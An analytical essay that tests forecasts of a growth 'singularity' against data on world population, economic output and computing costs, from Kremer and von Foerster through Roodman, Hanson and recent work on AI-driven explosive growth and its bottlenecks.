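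Growth also slowed for long periods. World population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, and didn't grow that fast again until after AD 1000, even though the population was several times larger by then. Kremer attributes some of the later setbacks to the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Such shocks could reasonably explain one bad century, but they are a less convincing explanation for a slowdown of more than a thousand years.

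He considers a rival explanation, that technological growth speeds up by itself, regardless of population size. To match the historical data, technology would have to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that amount.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

World totals can't separate the effect of population from that of anything else that grew over the same period, so Kremer looked for places that had developed independently. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and nearly ended contact between them. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been ahead in technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

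| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. Kremer calculates that the probability of the four regions falling into this order by chance is one in 24. He adds a fifth case, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. That lowers the probability to one in 120.

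The order is striking, but the model doesn't match the sizes of the differences. Kremer chose a strength for the loop that gave the right density for Europe, Asia and Africa. That strength was more than six times the one he had found in the world data, and with it the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. He suggests that differences in land quality, errors in the starting population or his simplified equations may be responsible.

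A comparison of four or five regions also can't rule out other causes. People reached the Americas late, and Europe and Asia had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Tasmanians lost the skill of making bone tools, which a model of steady improvement can't explain. Some of the oldest pottery in the world comes from Japan, though Kremer counts ancient Japan as another isolated and backward region. The comparison makes it more plausible that population matters for technology, but gives little evidence of how strongly.

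### How falling fertility broke the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population responds instantly to any gain in income. In his fuller version, there is a limit to how fast population can grow. As technology improves more and more quickly, population can't keep up, so income per head starts to rise. At low incomes, rising income makes population grow faster because fewer people die. Beyond a certain income, parents have fewer children and population growth slows.

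Economists offer several reasons for the fall. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, especially women with better job opportunities. Education also tends to reduce family size. Demographers had described this change, which they call the demographic transition, well before 1960. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

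The loop therefore ended because ideas had made people rich enough that greater wealth no longer produced larger populations. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, the world's 8 billion people would now be increasing by more than 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent.

Kremer ran a standard test for a break in the trend at 1970, adjusting for the unequal periods, and found little evidence of one, even though growth had already levelled off. He believed in the break mainly because he could explain it. It may take decades of further data to show statistically that a long-run trend has ended.

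The other half of the loop, in which more people produce more ideas, may still work. In Kremer's model, a stable population can keep technology growing at a constant rate or, if ideas get harder to find, at a falling one. Neither case leads to a convergence date unless something else makes the number of researchers accelerate again. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could do this.

### When hyperbolic growth began and ended

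Physicists have returned to the 1960 curve in recent years, and most now apply it to a much shorter period. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) tests it with a graph of 1 divided by the growth rate. For a hyperbola, this value equals the time left until the convergence date divided by k, so it should fall in a straight line and reach zero at that date. The paper finds such a line from about 1680 to 1966, with a convergence date of 2026. Since 1966, the growth rate has fallen instead of rising.

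The 206 data points were produced by combining estimates from several sources, rejecting apparent gross errors and smoothing the rest. Neighbouring points therefore aren't independent, and the series contains less information than 206 separate estimates would. Smoothing makes it possible to calculate growth rates for centuries without censuses, but it also makes those rates more regular.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, sees three hyperbolas with transitions between them. *Hominid evolution* (2010) keeps a single curve from the Stone Age onwards but moves its end to about 2040.

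| Source | Hyperbolic periods | Date of the last convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1–1958 | 2026.87 |
| Nielsen | 10,000–500 BC, 500–1200, 1400–1950 | not compared here |
| *Hominid evolution* | Stone Age to 2000 | about 2040 |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | 1680–1966 (the latest of several) | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 | 2030 |

The curve in *Hominid evolution* shows that a later date helps little. It gives 6.0 billion people for 2000, which is close to the actual population, but 12 billion for 2020, which is about 50% too high.

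The end dates of the hyperbolic periods range from 1950 to 2000 partly because researchers look for different signs that the period ended. The growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, but the population wasn't clearly below the hyperbolic curve until the 1990s. The 1960s are the better guide to when the mechanism changed.

Yakovenko argues that growth can't keep speeding up once it reaches the timescale of a human life, so he replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. His curve is symmetrical, so population would drop to 5.82 billion by 2062. The forecast already looks wrong, because he starts from 8.06 billion people in 2023, and at the recent increase of about 70 million a year, the population would pass his maximum two and a half years later. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s.

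Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, offer one equation for every period:

dy/dt = (y/τ)·exp(K·y)

Here y is population, τ sets the timescale, and K is unrelated to the K of 1960. When K is positive, growth accelerates and population can become infinite, but when K is negative, the growth rate falls as population rises. The fitted value of K is 0.072 before about 1970 and −0.032 afterwards. The equation describes both periods well, but it doesn't specify when K should change sign, so a forecaster using it in 1965 would have had no warning of the change.

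### What the failure shows

One view is that the 1960 law was false. Critics said so at once, and the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale was among those who objected in 1961. According to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, early critics complained that the prediction was outlandish and that the formula was suspiciously simple and had no supporting model.

Birth rates already showed that the formula would eventually fail. A population can't grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies, and countries with very high fertility have about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, which limits growth to about 5 per cent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5 per cent in 2007, so it had to fail by then unless births rose to levels that hardly any country has recorded. But a critic in 1961 couldn't have used a similar argument to predict that the growth rate would start falling within the decade.

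Others regard the formula as a good description of a period that has ended. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) argues that the 1960 result really implied that a centuries-old pattern was about to change radically. Kremer's work supports a limited version of this view, because it explains both the acceleration and the slowdown. But the formula fits the data before 1600 too poorly to be a single law covering two thousand years. Defending the formula this way also means giving up the date it predicts. If a law holds only until its mechanism changes, a forecaster has to predict that change without help from the fitted curve.

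A third group thinks von Foerster never expected the forecast to come true. Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in Science, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", covers the forecast's early successes and eventual failure. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) objects that Birchenall overlooks the humour in von Foerster's paper. Rocha, a complexity scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says he wanted to show that extrapolation is hopeless when a system can adapt, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

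The paper offers some support for this reading. Its subtitle says population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and its final pages call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady. The paper calculates that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. MacEachern reports in Mapping Ignorance that the rate is now slightly less than half the 1960 level. The paper suggested using laws and taxes, but much of the actual fall came from parents wanting smaller families.

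But the paper also makes unconditional claims. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and says the date can be predicted to within about ten years. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers and found no clear statement of what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print without ever calling it a joke. In a private reply to a pregnant Canadian woman who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies, he promised to use what influence he had to support women's right to choose.

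Whether he made a warning that succeeded or a forecast that failed matters for judging him, but much less for judging the method, because the population figures are the same either way. The hyperbola stayed within about 12 per cent of the actual population for thirty years after publication, but its convergence date was still wrong.

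## Testing the claim on world economic output

World population stopped following its accelerating trend in the 1960s, but a defender of the convergence argument can reply that population was the wrong quantity to measure. Richer parents had fewer children, yet the economy kept growing. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, may be a better guide. Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. In his model, output becomes infinite in about 2047, only seven years after Schmidhuber's date.

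### Where the figures come from

Nobody recorded output for most of those 12,000 years, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person, in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE he assumes 4 million people with incomes of $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence, which puts world output at $1.6 billion. His ancient population figures come from the same historical atlas that Kremer used. For income from the year 1 onwards he relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put the world average at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. By 2019, world output had reached $73.6 trillion.

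Before 1500, the world output series mostly tracks population. Between the year 1 and 1500, population grew about 2.5-fold, while income per person grew by only a fifth. The output figures therefore can't independently confirm that growth was speeding up in ancient times. They add information mainly about the last few centuries, when incomes rose.

Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, because published error ranges run from 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE to 1 per cent for 2000. After 1950 he uses roughly one figure per decade, because yearly figures include business cycles, in which weak years tend to follow strong ones. He suspects that these cycles make the long-run tendency to accelerate look smaller than it is.

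### A growth curve with random shocks

The hyperbolas fitted to population run smoothly, but history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman adds these as random shocks. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is gross world product and B is the scale effect. The constant δ covers steady losses, such as equipment that wears out and skills that people forget. A shock has lasting effects because it changes y, and later growth depends on y. If a plague shrinks the economy, for example, the next generation starts from a smaller base and its economy grows more slowly, which can delay later increases in output.

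The full equation uses stochastic calculus, the mathematics of random change that economists also use to price financial options:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the predictable change over an instant, dt. In the second part, dW is a random shock and σ scales it. Roodman chose the square-root term because it makes the equation solvable, though he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. With the solution, he can calculate the probability of each figure given the one before it, whether the two are 5,000 years apart or nine. He then looks for the constants that make the whole record most probable.

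His preferred fit gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy twice as large then grows about 46 per cent faster. Exponential growth, with a B of 0, is eleven standard errors away. The median date for infinity is 2047, and the 95 per cent range runs from 2031 to 2063. Other choices of data move the result by a decade or so:

| Data | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
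| Same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

If the model starts from 2019 output, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That number accounts for random variation within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. The same equation does badly on related quantities. For population, the median date of reaching infinity is 2175, and for income per person, the typical modeled history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. Roodman argues that the equation suits output better because societies reinvest output in whatever makes them productive, but can't reinvest income per person in the same way.

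### How well the model fits

To compare the model with history, Roodman ran it 10,000 times with random variation, starting each run from world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same work, plots twenty of these runs. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 10,000 runs, so real history looks typical of what the model produces.

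This is weaker support than it seems. Roodman fitted the model to the same record, so the runs should centre on it. The runs also vary enormously, and half of them reach infinite output by 1527.

He also ran an out-of-sample test, which is much harder to pass. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output that year, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the earlier surprises, so growth during the industrial revolution was too fast for the model. All four figures since 1990 have been at low percentiles, which means recent growth has been too slow for it. If the model were right, the percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values.

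The predicted date has also moved. In a side test, Roodman stopped his data in 2000 and got a median date of 2031, so the next nineteen years of data moved the date sixteen years later, to 2047. When he used an older output series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the date was 2022, and no explosion occurred that year.

### A check against growth in 2026

A simplified version of the model, without shocks or steady losses, shows how fast the world should be growing now. For a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate depends only on B and the time left before the convergence date, T:

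growth rate = 1/(B × (T − t))

With T at 2047, there are 21 years left in 2026. With B at 0.55, growth in 2026 should be 1/(0.55 × 21), or about 8.7 per cent a year, and the next doubling should take 21 × (1 − 2^(−0.55)), or about 6.7 years.

Actual growth is less than half as fast. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2 per cent in 2026 and 3.3 per cent in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 per cent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.2 per cent, output takes 22 years to double.

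The simplified curve reached today's growth rate of 3.2 per cent in about 1990. Even if T were 2063, the end of Roodman's 95 per cent range, the curve would give growth of 4.9 per cent in 2026. Keeping B at 0.55 and starting from today's growth rate moves T, the convergence date, to about 2083.

The shortfall has been growing, which is more telling than one slow year would be, since shocks can push growth off the curve for a time. The curve rises from $73.6 trillion in 2019 to about $124 trillion in 2026, while seven years of growth at 3.2 per cent would give only $92 trillion.

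The acceleration stopped about half a century ago. *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the eighth ending in 1975. With B at 0.55, each doubling should take 68 per cent as long as the one before, so the next should have taken about ten years. It took about twenty, and doublings have not become quicker since.

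### What the infinity stands for

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He names three things his model leaves out that matter more as growth speeds up. First, inventions take time to spread, whereas his equation lets each tiny improvement raise output everywhere at once. With delays, output can become enormous but never infinite. Second, people change how much they save and what they invest in when their circumstances change. Third, production uses up energy and natural resources.

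In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that sunlight slowly renewed and production depleted. Growth took off about a thousand years sooner than without them, but the resources then collapsed and output fell towards zero. An accelerating economy can therefore end in a crash. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, and he considers AI the most likely cause of any explosion. This reading is easier to defend than a predicted date but harder to test, because both a boom and a collapse would fit it.

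The instability comes from letting output improve technology. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids it by assuming technology improves at a constant rate whatever the economy does. Roodman shows the difference with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Suppose that in a generation, investment adds one unit to each of the four, doubling them all. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds 4 units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later, investment has added another 36 units to each input, and output is 42 × 42 = 1,764.

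Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at 1, the same rule would have given 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

This loop slows as research gets harder, but it doesn't necessarily stop. In Roodman's illustrative model, economic growth remains explosive unless each 1 per cent advance in technology makes further research spending about 9 per cent less productive. He calculates from American data since 1930 that the actual loss is about 3 per cent.

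### Growth in separate modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees no single accelerating curve in the same history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divides two million years of output into growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth with transitions between them. His preferred fit, from a revision in 2000, has three:

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
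|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson treats the industrial revolution as a very gradual transition, in which the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. He also tried a simpler fit, a sum of four exponentials, in which industry has dominated since 1903 and doubles output every 15 years.

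Hanson assumes the next mode will speed up growth about as much as earlier ones did. In the preferred fit, doubling times fell by factors of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He is much less sure of the timing. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

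In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson rounds the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years and expects the next to be between a week and a month. His figures don't quite support this range, because he says earlier transitions sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

Hanson's curves miss the data by less than 2 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But each of his fits has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. He ran a better test on data ending in 1900. The simpler fit predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, impressively close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The preferred fit predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition forty years later than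 the fit to the full data did.

Growth since 2000 has fallen short of both versions. The preferred fit implies growth of about 5.7 per cent a year in 2026, on the way up to 11 per cent, and the simpler one implies about 4.6 per cent. Part of the gap comes from measurement. Roodman notes that De Long's figures include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would raise measured growth from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent, still below both implied rates.

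Hanson's account does not by itself escape the convergence argument. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, but Roodman points out that a cascade of ever faster exponential modes would still produce a singularity. Ten doublings of two weeks each take 20 weeks. If the following mode were 150 times faster, its ten doublings would take less than a day. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

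The weakness of this forecast is that it rests on only two transitions between human economies, or three if the growth of brains counts. Hanson also calls the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. Two or three cases may show that large jumps are possible, but they are hardly enough to predict when the next one will come.

### Whether the early acceleration happened

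In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questions whether there was a long trend. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

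The early trend is sensitive to changes in a single population estimate. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The next table shows how the trend changes if the estimate for the year 1 is 50% higher, at 255 million.

| Average growth per year | 170 million in the year 1 | 255 million in the year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to the year 1 | 0.037 per cent | 0.042 per cent |
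| The year 1 to 1500 | 0.061 per cent | 0.034 per cent |

With the usual figure, growth speeds up by almost two-thirds, but with the higher one it slows down. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman's range for the year 1 is 75 per cent either way. His test with altered figures doesn't address this, because it raises or lowers all the old figures together.

Growth did speed up around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump explains this at least as well as a long trend. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in earlier growth, some of which came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals. Roodman's test supports the idea of a jump, since a model trained on earlier history failed to predict output in 1820, 1870 or 1913. Roodman has accepted that growth may come in episodes.

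But Roodman also replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value of B. Kremer's theory sets B at 1, but any B above 0 sends the curve to infinity, and Roodman's estimate is only 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 therefore doesn't rule out the singularity.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't fix the problems with the early data. When Garfinkel fitted B to population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0). A smaller B also makes the convergence date later. With growth at 3.2 per cent in 2026, a B of 0.5 puts the date in the late 2080s, but a B of 0.1 puts it more than 300 years away. For projected output to become infinite before 2100, B has to be at least 0.42.

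Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But growth plainly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and he argued that three separate exponentials fit that period very badly. They also need more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy could take a few centuries and need not follow a neat curve. Data since 1500 can't distinguish a long trend from a slow one-off transition, because both would produce several centuries of acceleration.

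### Machines in place of people

A forecaster may not need to resolve the uncertainty about ancient economic output if the mechanism behind the acceleration can start again. Kremer's feedback loop ended when higher incomes stopped producing larger populations. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can substitute for human labour. If they can, a company with one capable AI researcher needs only more computers and electricity to run a second. Output can then pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

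Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that only a technology as general as machine intelligence could start a new growth mode. Radical improvements in manufacturing would mostly cut the cost of factory equipment, which makes up less than a tenth of the American economy, while wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He expected machine intelligence to come from scanning human brains and simulating them on computers, but his economic argument applies to any machine that does most mental work as well as a person.

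Tom Davidson made a detailed case for this in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year, which doubles it in under three years. The simplified 2047 curve reaches that rate in about 2040. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and were more guarded. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, because an AI workforce could expand quickly and restore the old feedback, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

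*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains how AI takes the place of population. Better efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which the paper calls "population growth for AI labor", while better capability makes each researcher more useful. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential progress.

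Whether the loop accelerates depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In a simplified case, machines do all the research, hardware stays the same and effort is counted as the total so far. If the return is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the total time for all the doublings converges to about nine years. If the return is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last and the total time grows without limit, so there is no convergence date.

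The forecast now depends on the return to AI research, which has to be estimated from measurements of AI research. Roodman's B describes a world in which people did the research, so the history of farming and industry can't provide this estimate. That history is still useful as evidence that feedback between output and ideas exists.

### Bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that the loop would run unimpeded, because research and production combine tasks that depend on one another. If machines instantly finish tasks that used to take 90 days of a 100-day project, the project still takes 10 days. Progress becomes ten times faster, then stays at that speed until machines take over more of the remaining work.

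*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models of this effect. In 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that automating research could in principle lead to a singularity, but that sectors which are hard to improve keep growth bounded. Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to the steps of research, and in his 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti, the limiting factor is human labour, which improves slowly. Davidson and colleagues disagree in another 2026 paper. In their model, growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

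The 100-day project shows how both results are possible. If machines do 90 per cent of the work, the project can go at most ten times faster. At 99 per cent the limit is a hundred times, and at 99.9 per cent it is a thousand. The economists therefore disagree mainly about how quickly machines can learn the last few tasks, and nobody can work that out from the long-run output data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies computing power and data as possible bottlenecks in addition to people. AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments. If research depends heavily on experiments, a million AI researchers sharing the same computers may achieve little more than a thousand would.

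Physical work is another possible bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than moving about and handling objects. It calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or if the value of an extra unit of it grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. Even with unlimited computing power, people would keep working if one such task were impossible to automate at any finite cost. If computing power is limited, a high but finite cost may be enough. The argument depends on the assumption about physical tasks, and would fail if robots became capable enough.

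The effect of AI on measured output is still small. According to Xinhua, the OECD says that investment in AI is supporting world growth, but fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI every day and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it. The OECD estimates that wider and more intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even an extra 0.6 points would leave world growth below 4 per cent, less than half of what the simplified 2047 curve requires.

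Slow growth today is weaker evidence against Hanson's next mode, because a new mode could begin in a part of the economy too small to affect the total. In Hanson's example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value, for example from 3.2 to 3.4 per cent. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. World output would give almost no warning of such a change, so a forecaster would have to look for early signs in the machines.

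## Testing the claim on computing power

The convergence argument's best data are on computing power, because engineers have always measured how fast their machines calculate. In 2006 Schmidhuber expected some computers to match a human brain in raw computing power by 2015, and single machines to approach all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. Both forecasts assumed that computers would keep getting about 1,000 times faster every decade.

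At that rate, the two dates are inconsistent. The world has about 8 billion brains, and an 8-billion-fold gain takes 33 years at a factor of 1,000 per decade. If a machine matched one brain in 2015, its successors would match all of them in 2048. By 2040 they would match about 32 million brains, less than half a per cent of humanity. Larger and more expensive machines could close the gap, but then the forecast would depend on spending as well as on improvements in chips.

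Steady exponential growth also has no convergence date, so a forecaster who relies on computing power needs either a threshold, such as matching the brain's computing power, or a growth rate that keeps rising. Kurzweil argued for both a threshold and a rising growth rate.

### From clerks to graphics chips

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. His unit of speed is that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. He had to chain different tests for different eras, which could have introduced a large error. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. It ran at 470 billion times human speed, compared with 410 billion in the chained index.

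By 2006 the cost of a calculation was about one seven-trillionth of what it had been when clerks did the work by hand. Nearly all of that fall came after 1944. The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times faster than a clerk. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, an adding machine outperformed a clerk by a factor of six.

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published a similar record in 1998, described smoother growth. Kurzweil traced it from electromechanical calculators through relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and chips. He wrote in 2001 that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, had doubled every two years from then until 1966, and was now doubling every year. His rate for 1910 to 1950 implies a gain of about 10,000-fold. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply a gain of about twelvefold over the same period,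 nearly all of it after 1945.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022, covering ordinary processors (CPUs) and the graphics processors (GPUs) that now do most AI work. Both studies report logarithmic rates, but Nordhaus uses natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Nordhaus's 21.6 per cent a year means a ninefold gain per decade, while Coyle and Hampton's 19.5 per cent means an 89-fold gain. The table converts all rates to gains per decade.

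| Period | Gain in computation per dollar, per decade |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 (Nordhaus) | 1.06-fold |
| 1945–1955 | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 1,690-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 440-fold |
| CPUs, 2000–2005 (Coyle and Hampton) | 89-fold |
| CPUs, 2005–2015 | 8-fold |
| CPUs, 2015–2022 | 1.4-fold |
| GPUs, 2006–2015 | 27-fold |
| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 6.5-fold |

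A convergence date would require these rates to keep rising, but they jump in the 1940s, are lower for three decades, jump again in the 1980s and then fall. The record fits the idea of successive technologies better. Progress slowed before microprocessors became dominant and then sped up enormously, although Nordhaus couldn't establish what caused the slowdown.

The most recent handover, from CPUs to GPUs, was weaker. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used less power, so chipmakers could pack in more of them without overheating the chip. When that stopped, CPU progress slowed and GPUs took over. But GPUs never improved as fast as CPUs once had, and their progress has slowed too. Coyle and Hampton conclude that progress slowed mainly after 2015, but their own CPU figures show a much bigger drop after 2005.

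The numbers depend on the test. Nordhaus compared two standard test suites on the same thirty machines and found annual improvements of 38 per cent on one and 24 per cent on the other. Over a decade, those rates compound to 45-fold and 11-fold. In Coyle and Hampton's data, one of the four CPU tests shows computation getting more expensive after 2015. Excluding that test, the last CPU figure would be about 2.5-fold.

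### Schmidhuber's rates

In 2006, it was fair to say that computing power had grown by a factor of 1,000 per decade over the previous twenty years. Schmidhuber (2012) widened the estimate to a factor of between 100 and 1,000 per decade for each euro spent. By then, even a factor of 100 was too high for GPUs.

Consumer graphics cards allow a rough check on later years. Nvidia's top card of 2006, the GeForce 8800 GTX, cost $599 and could do about 346 billion operations a second. Its RTX 5090 launched in 2025 at $1,999 and does about 105 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 140 times as much computation 18 years later. A hundredfold increase per decade would have given 4,000 times as much, and a thousandfold increase would have given 250,000 times as much.

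AI programs can often work with less precise numbers. The 5090 is about 16 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, which raises the gain to about 2,300-fold. That is still below Schmidhuber's lower rate, and chip designers can't keep reducing precision to gain speed, because a number needs at least one bit. At full precision, the 5090 gives almost the same computation per dollar of list price as the RTX 4090 did in 2022.

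Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on much faster progress. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, about two trillion times what $1,000 of graphics cards provided in 2025. That increase would take about 150 years at the rate GPU performance per dollar improved from 2015 to 2022. It would take about 38 years, until 2063, at the rate of 1985–1995, the fastest decade in Nordhaus's record.

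### Chips, money and training runs

These figures may surprise readers who follow AI, because the computation used to train the largest systems has grown far faster than 1,000-fold per decade. Computation per dollar, computation per training run and money spent are different quantities, and comparing two well-known systems shows how much they can differ. AlexNet was the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. OpenAI never published GPT-4's details, so the GPT-4 figures are outside estimates. The chip prices are approximate.

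| | AlexNet | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Price of the chips | $1,000 (2 chips) | $375 million (25,000 chips) | 375,000 |
| Operations per second per dollar | 3.2 billion | 21 billion | 6.6 |
| Days of training | 5 to 6 | about 95 | 17 |

The last three ratios multiply to about 42 million, and slightly better use of the chips can account for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending contributed almost three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation about a tenth. A forecast made in 2012 from chip prices alone would have missed nearly all of the growth, even if it had predicted those prices exactly.

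Spending on training runs can't keep growing at its recent rate. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs was rising 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, a single run would cost more than today's annual world output by about 2040.

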